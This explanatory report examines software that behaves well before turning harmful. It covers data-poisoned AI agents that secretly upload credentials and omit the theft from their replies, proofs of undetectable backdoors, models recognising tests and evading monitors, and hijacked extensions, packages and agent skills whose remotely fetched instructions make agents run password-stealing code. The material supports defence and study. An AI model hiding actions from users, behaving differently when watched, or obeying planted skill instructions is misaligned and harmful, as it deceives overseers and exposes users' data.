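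The agents also rarely disclosed the theft. None of their replies mentioned it under *greedy decoding*, a setting in which a model always picks the most likely next token. With more randomness, an average of less than 0.4% did. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned models had learned to omit the upload by training on replies that left it out, without any separate reward for secrecy.

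Once an agent has been right for a while, many users stop checking its commands and read only its summary. Their ratings would therefore reflect the finished job even after the thefts began.

The smaller model also stole in 0.3% of ordinary requests. At that rate, the chance that it would get through 10,000 uses without a theft is less than one in a trillion, so anyone who had logged and checked its commands would have had very strong evidence well before 2026. One of the six poisoned versions stole nothing in its 1,000 ordinary requests under greedy decoding, so a log of commands might have taken longer to expose that version.

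Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data over 161 training runs. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determined whether the backdoor took hold. Chance also affected the results. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training error, but the rate of theft on triggered requests ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A company that trains on someone else's data therefore can't tell from its own training figures whether its model has picked up a backdoor.

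A backdoor can also come from someone other than the original publisher. Volunteers soon re-release popular models in compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, and many people use only those versions. Whoever compresses a model could add a backdoor, and users would trust the altered copy because of the original's reputation.

### Why 18 benchmarks missed it

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions, and publishers use benchmark scores to advertise their models. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them, covering general knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety.

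| Average score on 18 benchmarks | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| Benign version | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Three poisoned versions | 45.5 to 46.2 | 55.4 to 56.1 |

The 8-billion-weight models all scored about the same. The smaller poisoned models scored around six points lower than the original, but the benign version lost slightly more, so the additional training explains the drop at least as well as the poison does. Someone who downloads a model usually has no benign version to compare it with.

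A benchmark reports an average. If a share *s* of its questions contain the trigger, and the model scores *B* on normal questions and *M* on triggered ones, then

$$
\text{score} = (1-s)B + sM
$$

For most triggers *s* is zero, and the score equals *B* whatever the hidden behaviour is. Even if 10 questions out of 10,000 contained the trigger and the model failed all of them, its score would fall by at most a tenth of a point. An attack like SilentCall could go unnoticed even with a larger *s*. A date trigger would be active in any test run in 2026 that gave the agent the true date. But the agent usually completes the requested job while also carrying out the theft, so *M* would be close to *B* on a benchmark that marks only the job.

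Some individual scores did differ. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the simplest poisoned 8-billion-weight model scored 84.6 and the benign version 92.3. Pallakonda and colleagues did only one benign training run at each size, so they could not tell whether this gap was due to chance. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the equivalent 4-billion-weight model scored 30.0 and the benign version 11.1. The poisoned models also did better on XSTest, a safety benchmark. A buyer who treated unusual scores as a sign of poison wouldn't know whether to look for high scores or low ones.

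The experiment covered one family of models, one trigger and one kind of theft, and involved no real customers. It directly tested whether benchmarks and correct answers can distinguish the two kinds of model. The conclusion about ratings is an inference, but it follows closely from the results because ordinary users would see less than the researchers did. A monitor that checked each command before it ran caught all the thefts it was shown.

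### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models there are limits to what any test can find. Their models are *classifiers*, which sort inputs into categories and do not write text. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key. Anyone who has the key can get an application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

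One construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier looks for a valid signature hidden in each application. If it finds one, it gives the answer that the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest classifier. Call the honest classifier *h* and the backdoored one *h̃*. For every efficient testing method *A* that can put questions to both of them,

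$$
\Pr\left[A \text{ finds an input } x \text{ with } \tilde h(x) \neq h(x)\right] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)
$$

Here λ measures the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of λ. "Efficient" means the method's running time grows no faster than some power of λ. The theorem holds for every way of training a classifier. It assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

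Suppose that only one 128-digit string of zeros and ones is valid for each application. The probability that a random application contains it is about 3 in 10³⁹. An honest user would practically never activate the backdoor by accident, so *q* is effectively zero. Seeing a few doctored applications would not help an investigator produce a new one.

Someone who opened up this classifier might still notice the machinery that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave another construction, which hides the backdoor even from a person who has all the weights and the training data. For every efficient method *D* that inspects a classifier and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor,

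$$
\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)
$$

An inspector would accuse the backdoored classifier almost exactly as often as the honest one. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and never trained. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key and use it on others.

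Neither theorem shows that today's language models contain such backdoors, or that someone could hide one from every inspector of a large model. Goldwasser and colleagues did prove that a trainer can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but further training by the standard method leaves its weights unchanged. A signature backdoor can therefore be made to survive safety training that uses this method. They left open whether the backdoor that escapes detection under full inspection could also survive further training.

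The theorems also apply only if the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a trigger rule that the model can learn only from the labels on poisoned examples. If training successfully plants the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. In experiments with four language models, the attacker's models applied a simple secret rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be unlearnable, neither did better than guessing.

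This helps investigators after an attack, when they have triggered inputs to study. It helps much less beforehand, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. The result also doesn't apply when a publisher writes a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who did this in 2024 using cryptography in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

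### Being tested as a trigger

A trigger that responds to signs of testing works only if the model can recognise a test, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* describes an early sign of this ability from 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus noticed an out-of-place sentence during a test and suggested that someone had put it there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention.

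In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 records of model activity from 61 sources. The best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. *EvalDetectBench* adds that the way of asking matters, and that using the same questions for every model can understate the score by up to 0.08.

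A model with a score of 0.95 may still be unable to hide frequent misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies its situation as real use, and it correctly detects 90% of tests. It would misbehave in one test out of ten, so its chance of passing 100 independent tests would be about 3 in 100,000. To have an even chance of passing them all, it would need to detect 99.3% of them. It could reach that rate by treating even slightly uncertain cases as tests, but then it would also behave well in much of its real use. This calculation is less reassuring if the tests are similar, because a model that detects one may detect them all.

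Language models' ability to recognize tests already causes problems for evaluators. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. OpenAI's September safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be weighed alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI's November card for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitors that read the model's reasoning.

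*EvalDetectBench* measures how well models can recognise tests. It leaves out whether they tend to act on what they recognise, because methods for measuring that are still immature.

### Possible, but how common?

Researchers planted the triggers in all of these backdoor experiments, so the results contain almost no information about *p*, the share of dormant models among those that people download. They do show that a model can hide harmful behaviour, that the behaviour can survive further training, and that the model can still score well. In the formula for clean uses, these findings bear on the likelihood ratio, which is close to 1 when the evidence is a benchmark score or a satisfied user.

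Matsuoka warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that any particular released model is malicious. In a review of evidence up to 5 August 2026, he found no public record of an attack in which a planted dormant rule was later triggered and caused destruction across many systems at once. This is some reason to think such attacks have been rare, though a dormant model would not yet have produced an incident to report. Estimating *p* properly would require examining a large sample of released models with a method that can find triggers not known in advance.

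## Apps, extensions and packages that turned harmful after an update

The evidence about language models that behave well until triggered comes almost entirely from laboratories. Ordinary software has a longer record of real attacks, and in many of the best-known ones, the harmful code came in an update.

### How a new release inherits an old rating

Suppose the calendar assistant's publisher releases a harmful version on a Monday. The store shows it with the listing's existing ratings, install count and badge. The store may review the release first, but according to Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* (2025), Google vets new browser extensions carefully and gives updates less attention. Phones and browsers then install the new version automatically. On Tuesday, a new user sees a 4.8 rating and a clean two-year record, but both come from people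 who had not used the version the new user is about to install.

An update can harm existing users even if they do nothing wrong. Datadog Security Labs illustrates this with the sample extension that programmers start from when writing add-ons for VS Code, a popular code editor. The sample only displays a greeting. Its publisher, or someone who hijacked the publisher's account, could replace the greeting with a command that downloads malware, and automatic updates would deliver the change to every installed copy.

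A programmer lists the code packages that a program needs and often accepts any recent version of each, so the newest release arrives the next time someone builds the program. Each package can bring in others. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on open-source packages, notes that package managers can install hundreds of packages automatically. The programmer may have checked the reputation of only the few they listed.

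### Extensions that turned after months or years

Koi Security, which sells tools for vetting extensions, began one investigation with Geco, a colour picker for Chrome. It had more than 100,000 installs, over 800 reviews, a verified badge and a featured place in the store. Geco picked colours as promised, but it also sent the address of every page its users visited to a remote server, which could redirect the browser to a different page. Koi connected it to 17 other extensions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge and named the campaign RedDirection. By Koi's count, the 18 extensions had 2.3 million users. The extensions had been harmless in earlier versions, some of them for years.

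Koi's researchers also uncovered ShadyPanda, two operations that together reached 4.3 million users. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) reports that five extensions, including one called Clean Master, accounted for 300,000 users. The other 4 million had installed five Edge extensions from the same publisher, which were part of a parallel spyware campaign. Only the first five extensions had the long clean period, which is usually given as seven years but was about six at most. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, they had behaved normally since 2018, until an update in mid-2024 made them download and run new code every hour.

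The group may not have planned the attack in 2018. A Koi researcher, quoted by Information Age, describes seven years of building trust before striking, but Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* dates the group's first malicious activity to 2023. Malwarebytes describes that activity as a simpler fraud, in which extensions inserted tracking codes to collect commission on users' purchases, and says the group learned from it that harmful updates could get through. A publisher that made honest extensions in 2018, started cheating in 2023 and became more ambitious in 2024 would have left the same history as one that had planned everything from the start.

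The evidence of a plan is even weaker for RedDirection. Shared code and similar servers suggest that one operator controlled the 18 extensions once they were harmful, but don't show who controlled the extensions during the clean years. Koi says attackers may have taken over extensions that were originally legitimate.

ThaiCERT's *Fake TikTok Downloader Extensions on Chrome and Edge* (2026) summarises research by the security company LayerX on extensions that claimed to download TikTok videos. LayerX counted more than 130,000 users. Many of the extensions behaved well for their first 6 to 12 months, and some earned a Featured badge, before they began collecting users' data. One honest developer might turn to harmful behaviour after a year, but when the same operation produces a series of extensions that all do so, the delay is more likely to be deliberate.

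The Android screen-recording app iRecorder appeared on Google Play in September 2021 without any harmful code. An update in August 2022 let it record sound through the phone's microphone and send the recordings to a server. By the time the security company ESET reported it in May 2023, the app had more than 50,000 installs. ESET said it had no evidence of whether the developer had planned this or someone else had introduced the change.

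An attacker can also create the appearance of a track record in a few days by publishing many working versions. In September 2025, someone published postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. It let AI agents send email through a mail service called Postmark, and it copied the name and code of Postmark's own project. The first 15 versions worked properly. The next one, released two days after the first, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

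### Extensions and apps that changed hands

The developer of QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images, advertised it for sale on a marketplace for extensions on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it (The Hacker News, 2026). The owner's address on the store page changed on 1 February 2026, and a harmful update followed on 17 February. By then QuickLens had 7,000 users and a Featured badge.

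The update kept the image search working, but it also removed security protections from the web pages users visited and contacted a server every five minutes for new code to run. John Tuckner of the security company Annex explained that the harmful code never appeared in the extension's own files. Someone inspecting them would have found only a function that creates an image on the page, which is normal for an image-search tool.

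The same developer had built ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users. It received a Featured badge in January 2025 and passed to a new owner in early 2026. It then showed users a fake Chrome update that led them to install a password-stealing program. Researchers believe that one attacker was behind both attacks, because the servers and methods matched. Advertising an extension for sale two days after publishing it suggests that the developer built it to sell, which is legal. Nothing in the reports shows that the developer knew what the buyer intended.

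Barcode Scanner, a long-established Android app, had more than 10 million installs when an update in December 2020 made it open adverts in users' browsers. The company named as its developer later said it had let the app's buyer issue an update before the transfer was complete. If that is true, the store page briefly named one company while another controlled the code.

Some packages change hands without payment. Ohm and colleagues describe how the alleged attacker behind the event-stream incident took over that popular npm package simply by asking its original developer to let them maintain it. At the time, 1,600 other packages used event-stream, and it averaged 1.5 million downloads a week. Registries can also reassign a name. *CHASE* (2026), which describes a system for analysing malicious Python packages, notes that the Python registry, PyPI, has a policy that lets a new owner take over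 the name of an abandoned package. This keeps useful software alive, and most people who adopt a neglected package presumably mean well, but the new owner inherits a reputation they did not earn.

### A package that an attacker controlled for three hours

Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to fetch data over the internet. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used its lead maintainer's account to publish two harmful versions. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the maintainer's description of what happened, which makes this one of the better-documented cases.

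About two weeks earlier, people posing as the founder of a real company had contacted the maintainer. They invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with the company's branding and what he believes were fake profiles of its staff. They then arranged a video meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was the missing part, which gave the attackers control of his machine and access to his npm account.

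The attacker published the first harmful version of axios at 00:21 UTC and another about 40 minutes later, for an older release line that some projects still use. Both versions brought in a second package, plain-crypto-js, which installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Outside researchers detected the attack around 01:00, and users began posting warnings on the project's page. The attacker used the hijacked account to delete them. Another member of the project noticed the deletions, alerted users and contacted npm, which removed the harmful versions at 03:15.

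For those three hours the attacker was, in practice, the publisher of axios. The name, age, download count and account name shown with the release all belonged to the real project. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of the evidence that registries record about each release, found that the attacker's version on the older release line listed the same account as the maintainers' previous version.

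The number of victims is much less certain. VentureBeat (2026) reports that axios normally gets more than 100 million downloads a week. That rate implies about 1.7 million downloads while the harmful versions were available, but many of those would have been of older versions. The security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication and confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its own customers, so the total could be far larger.

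An earlier hijack shows that a large audience doesn't always mean large damage. In September 2025, a developer entered a password and a one-time code on a fake npm website (Krebs on Security, 2025). The attackers used the account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The code was aimed narrowly at stealing cryptocurrency, and the attack appears to have ended quickly.

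### When the maintainer is the attacker

In the xz Utils case of 2024, the attacker became a trusted contributor instead of stealing an account or buying a name. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful fixes. Other accounts complained that its one overworked maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually took on more responsibility and eventually published the project's releases.

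Two of those releases, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. On many Linux servers, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login system. Ordinary use could not have triggered it, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then the harmful versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux and a few that adopt new software quickly.

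Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* calls this the work of a single compromised maintainer. That is slightly misleading, because nobody is known to have broken into Jia Tan's account. Whoever ran it had earned the position through more than two years of real work. The attack depended on one person's trust in another, and the usual public signals played little part. The long wait suggests that the attack was planned, and the complaints from other accounts make that more likely, though nobody has publicly identified the people responsible.

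A genuine maintainer's intentions can also change. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites colors, faker and node-ipc, three npm packages whose own maintainers released destructive updates in protest. Node-ipc's update tried to overwrite files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The maintainers probably had no plans to do this when people started to rely on their packages, so even a perfect investigation of their motives then would have found nothing.

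### The cases compared

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a count that comes only from a security company. The other figures are install or download counts, which can include people who never ran the harmful version.

| Component | Time clean | Signals it held | What changed | Users exposed | Time to discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | Up to six years | Featured and verified badges | An update from the same group | 300,000† | About 17 months | A security company |
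| RedDirection's 18 extensions | Years, in some cases | Badges, reviews, installs | Updates; earlier control unclear | 2.3 million† | Unknown | A security company |
| QuickLens | Four months | Featured badge | New owner | 7,000 | Weeks | Security researchers |
| Barcode Scanner | Several years | Over 10 million installs | Sale in progress, by the seller's account | Over 10 million | Weeks | Users |
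| iRecorder | 11 months | Over 50,000 installs | An update; motive unknown | Over 50,000 | Up to nine months | A security company |
| postmark-mcp | Two days | 15 versions, a known company's name | An update from the same account | About 1,600 downloads | About a week | A security company |
| axios | Over ten years | Over 100 million downloads a week | Stolen account | At least 135 infected systems† | About 40 minutes | Researchers and users |
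| xz Utils | Over two years of contributions | Another maintainer's trust | A trusted maintainer's release | No reliable count | Five weeks | An engineer investigating slow logins |

Discovery took from 40 minutes to more than a year, and the number of users doesn't explain the difference. ShadyPanda's five extensions had 300,000 users and stayed harmful for about 17 months. Axios is used by programmers, and security companies watch popular npm packages closely, so many people were in a position to examine the new code, but few people examine a browser extension's code. Ordinary users found the problem with Barcode Scanner because the adverts appeared on their screens. The others were mostly invisible to users, and researchers found them by examining code or network traffic. None of these cases was discovered through a falling rating.

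### What store review catches

The earlier finding that thousands of lookalikes of banned extensions remained in the Chrome store comes from a larger analysis by Moreno and colleagues of how Google polices the store. They estimated that 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones Google had already taken down. The median time from the release of an offending version to its removal was 581 days for all rule-breaking extensions, including an allowance for those still in the store, and 282 days for those Google labelled as malware. Of the extensions Google removed, 13% were taken down within a month and 4% within a week.

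Most of these extensions were more a nuisance than a danger. In the 65 largest groups of lookalikes, 83% of extensions showed wallpaper whenever the user opened a new tab. Google bans publishers from flooding the store with near-identical extensions of this kind. The figures also depend on a similarity tool that judged 83% of its 220 test pairs correctly. The 282-day median for malware is the most relevant figure here, and it has the advantage of using Google's own labels.

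Better matching against banned extensions would catch many copies. It would help less with an extension like Clean Master, because a harmful update may resemble the extension's own approved earlier version more than anything on the banned list. Outside scanners would not have solved the problem either. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and a further 3% were on record but no program had flagged them.

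A store can also remove an extension without removing it from people's computers. Datadog Security Labs notes that some marketplaces for developers' tools uninstall malicious software, while others only remove the listing. Since version 117, Chrome has disabled extensions labelled as malware, so a delay before Google labels an extension matters more than any delay afterwards.

A publisher can also replace a harmful version with a harmless one. The Hacker News reports that three extensions in the Urban family, including Urban VPN Proxy, returned to the Chrome store after Google had removed them for collecting users' conversations with AI chatbots. The publisher had replaced them with harmless versions in January 2026, a few weeks after researchers exposed the practice. Anyone who reviewed only the current version would have approved it without learning anything about what the publisher might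 release next.

### New and obscure malware is far more common

These cases may have become famous because they were unusual, since an attack on a package that nobody uses doesn't make the news. If most malicious software is new and obscure, preferring established components might still be good advice.

Most malicious packages seem to have been malicious from their first release. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) examined 4,456 malicious packages and found that only 22 of them (0.5%) were listed with a range of affected versions. A warning about a good package that turned bad would normally name only the bad versions, so the other 99.5% were probably malicious from the start. This is an inference from how people write warnings, not a direct check of each package's history.

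Santos-Grueiro went through every npm malware warning in GitHub's public database from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages, defined as those with at least three apparently clean versions that were at least 30 days older than the first malicious one. These are a small share of malicious npm packages under either of two estimates. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) lists 146,237 malicious npm packages, which would make the share about 1%, although the two counts come from different databases and periods. Sonatype's total, which covers npm and four other sources, is 1.233 million, so the share could be closer to 0.1%.

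The risk to established packages varies over time. OpenSourceMalware estimates that legitimate packages taken over by an attacker made up less than 10% of each week's new reports for most of the first quarter of 2026. The share jumped in March and rose again in May, largely because of one group's campaigns. Santos-Grueiro's 1,654 packages came from only 33 incidents. In 17 of these, which he calls waves, three or more packages turned harmful in quick succession, as happens when malicious code steals one developer's credentials and uses them to infect that developer's other packages. Because harmful updates cluster in this way, a company that relies on 200 established packages may go a year without trouble and then find several of them infected in the same week.

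A rule of using only established packages would screen out roughly 99% of malicious ones, but a much smaller share of the harm. Suppose that 99 obscure malicious packages reach 50 people each, and one hijacked established package reaches 500,000. The rule blocks 99 of the 100 packages, but those account for only 4,950 of the 504,950 people exposed, or about 1%. These numbers are invented, and real obscure packages vary widely in reach. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) identified 18 malicious packages with more than 100,000 downloads each, and warned that automated systems inflate such counts.

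People catch malicious code sooner in popular packages, an advantage that this example leaves out. The same 2020 study found that malicious packages with more downloads tended to survive for fewer days. In Ohm and colleagues' collection of 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019, the median time before a public report was 67 days. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026, and these stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Someone who installs a well-known package at a random time is therefore unlikely to do so during the few hours when a malicious release is available. An obscure package can last much longer. *CHASE* mentions one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and remained on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

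Popularity is less reassuring for browser extensions. Hsu and colleagues found plenty of popular malware among them, and ShadyPanda's extensions were not stopped quickly even though they were popular. Still, half of the extensions that Google removed for any reason had 12 users or fewer, according to Moreno and colleagues.

These shares cover only malware that has been detected. Automated scanners are good at spotting new packages that steal passwords as soon as they are installed, and can find thousands in a week. A dormant component with a million users is not counted until it turns harmful. Established components therefore probably make up a larger share of all malicious components than the known share, but nobody can calculate how much larger from these databases.

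Attackers can also adapt to a filter. OpenSourceMalware reports that a growing number of packages built to do harm now start out benign to avoid detection. A rule against components less than a month old would have stopped postmark-mcp but no other component in the table. The rule could still have protected people from the axios attack if they had also applied it to axios's dependencies, because one of them, plain-crypto-js, had first appeared on npm only 18 hours earlier.

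## Agent skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere

An agent skill that takes some of its instructions from a web page can turn harmful without a new release. Most attacks on apps, extensions and packages leave behind a new release that an investigator can compare with the old one.

Suppose the calendar assistant is an AI agent and its user adds a skill for booking meeting rooms. The skill's main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) explain in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that an agent sees only this summary until a task seems to match, and opens the skill's other documents and scripts only when it needs them. An agent can therefore have dozens of skills without reading them all for every request.

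Once the agent has loaded the text, it treats it with roughly the same authority as a request typed by the user, according to The Hacker News. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a skill has the same access as the agent itself. A phone app, by contrast, has its own permissions, which the user can refuse. The room-booking skill would have access to everything the assistant could already reach, including the calendar, the mail and any saved passwords.

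Now suppose the file sends the agent to the room company's website for the current booking steps. A reviewer who approves the file has approved only an address, since the agent will follow whatever steps are posted there when it visits.

Skills usually link to outside instructions for a legitimate reason. Setup steps for new software change often, and a skill that copied them would soon be out of date. The practice is also common. The security company AIR counted more than 17,800 public AI add-ons that drew instructions from unverified outside sources, with a combined 6.7 million installations, according to SiliconANGLE.

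### Where skills come from

By May 2026, according to Saha and colleagues, ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, offered 64,000 skills, and Skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel, offered 91,000. *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, reports that ClawHub stores the skills itself, while Skills.sh only keeps a list, and its tool downloads each skill from the publisher's GitHub project. Skills.sh lists a skill when somebody installs it with that tool, so the publisher never has to sign in.

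A listing on skills.sh is therefore a pointer to content stored elsewhere. On skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, a similar marketplace, Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings led to seven GitHub projects under abandoned account names. A stranger could have registered those names and taken over the skills, along with their install counts. The vulnerable skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The researchers registered account names to keep attackers out and warned the marketplaces.

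Skills.sh also shows the GitHub stars of the project that contains a skill, and one project can hold many skills. For example, skills.sh's *find skills* (2026) shows 3,900 installs beside 86,000 stars, which people may have given for something else in the project.

### AIR's experiment

In June 2026, AIR reported an experiment on real users. Its researchers built a skill called brand-landingpage, advertised as a way to create a company web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. They said this took less than an hour. They then proposed adding the skill to a GitHub project that had 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. The project accepted it after a few days, and the skill could then display the project's stars. Other projects have bought stars, but AIR paid nothing for these, which people had given the project before it included the skill.

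AIR also ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those that skills.sh uses, and all of them marked it safe. The skill sent the agent to an outside page for all its setup instructions. At first, that page led to Google's documentation. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

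From those messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. This is better evidence than an install count because it records agents that actually followed the changed page. But only AIR has the messages, and The Hacker News advises scepticism about the figure because AIR was launching a managed marketplace for skills and advertised it at the end of its report. The same doubt applies to AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent it reached.

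Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the parts of the story that had left public traces on GitHub: the proposal to add the skill, its review and the file itself, which was still available in September. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file, only an address that resembled the name of Google's tool but belonged to AIR. The rest of the file would have read the same if the author had meant no harm, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1, in the terms used earlier for clean records.

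The clean verdicts come from AIR's own tests, but they are plausible, because such scanners judge the files they receive at one moment and can miss content that is stored elsewhere or changes later. A reviewer who knew Google's real address could have caught this skill, but that check would not help with a page that changes after its rightful owner sells it or loses control of it. Anyone who still has brand-landingpage installed depends on AIR, or whoever owns the address next, to keep the page harmless.

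### Copies that were clean for six days

A real attacker used a similar delay the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an account that copied the public project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name on 2 July. The project included several useful skills, which were on skills.sh by 5 July. One already showed 2,264 installs, and the skills' files were still exact copies of the real ones.

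The attacker altered the skills on 11 July. A new setup document told agents to fetch and run a program from the attacker's server, and the program collected passwords and access keys. That day the skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list, with 46,600 installs shown across six of them. They kept trending during July. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

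By then the install counters for the whole family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million. Someone who installed six of the skills would have added six to that total, and reinstalling them could have added more. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so even if every install was genuine, the number of people may have been a small fraction of 1.7 million. An install also didn't necessarily lead to a theft, because an agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip itself. Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were.

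The same attacker published two password-stealing packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Other researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. Zenity came across the skills while testing a large batch for a conference talk. The marketplace has removed them, but copies that people had already installed remain, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says users must delete those themselves.

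The six clean days resemble the two days over which postmark-mcp accumulated a version history. Neither attacker needed years of good service, because the marketplace showed users a new name almost immediately. The copied skills' quality, and much of their apparent legitimacy, came from the genuine project.

### False popularity and unreviewed updates

Orca Security, another security company, tested whether an attacker could fake the popularity as well. It studied a prominent skills marketplace, which it did not name, and found that anyone could raise a skill's install count without installing the skill. The marketplace scanned each skill when it first appeared and again only after it became popular. Its update command updated every installed skill at once, and users could not review the changes or exclude individual skills from the update.

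Orca published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the scan and then changed the instructions. Orca also raised the install count to several thousand, which put the skill on the marketplace's home page. Real users installed the changed version while the page still showed the clean result for the old one. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill, but Orca says it had spread widely by then.

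In another test, Orca changed the instructions after people had installed the skill, and they received the new version the next time they ran the update command. Orca says that all of its attacks ran code on real users' machines. The code reported only each computer's name and network address.

An accurate count would have shown that few people had tried the skill, and a fresh scan might have detected the new instructions. Instead, the count and scan result on the page both made the skill look safer than it was, so a user who compared them would have found that they agreed.

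### Skills that were harmful from the first day

The best-known attacks using agent skills happened earlier, and most involved no delay. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* reports that attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools and used them to persuade users to run commands that installed password-stealing software. Trend Micro found one version that presented the malware as software the skill required.

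These skills were not components that behaved well until triggered, and most had no record at all. They succeeded because ClawHub accepted new skills with little checking and people were willing to try them. Avoiding skills without some months of honest use would have been a good defence in January, but a much weaker one against AIR's skill, which appeared inside an established project.

Published counts of malicious skills differ widely, mainly because researchers counted different things at different times. The table adds two sources. The first is a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, titled *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). The second is *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study of two marketplaces by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues.

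| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 27 January to 2 February | Malicious skills published on ClawHub in two batches | 414 |
| ThaiCERT | 27 January to 1 February | Harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub | Over 230 |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | First weeks of the platform | Share of the OpenClaw skills it analysed that carried malware | About 17% |
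| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Early 2026 | Confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills | 76 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Early 2026 | Skills with at least one critical security problem | 13.4% |
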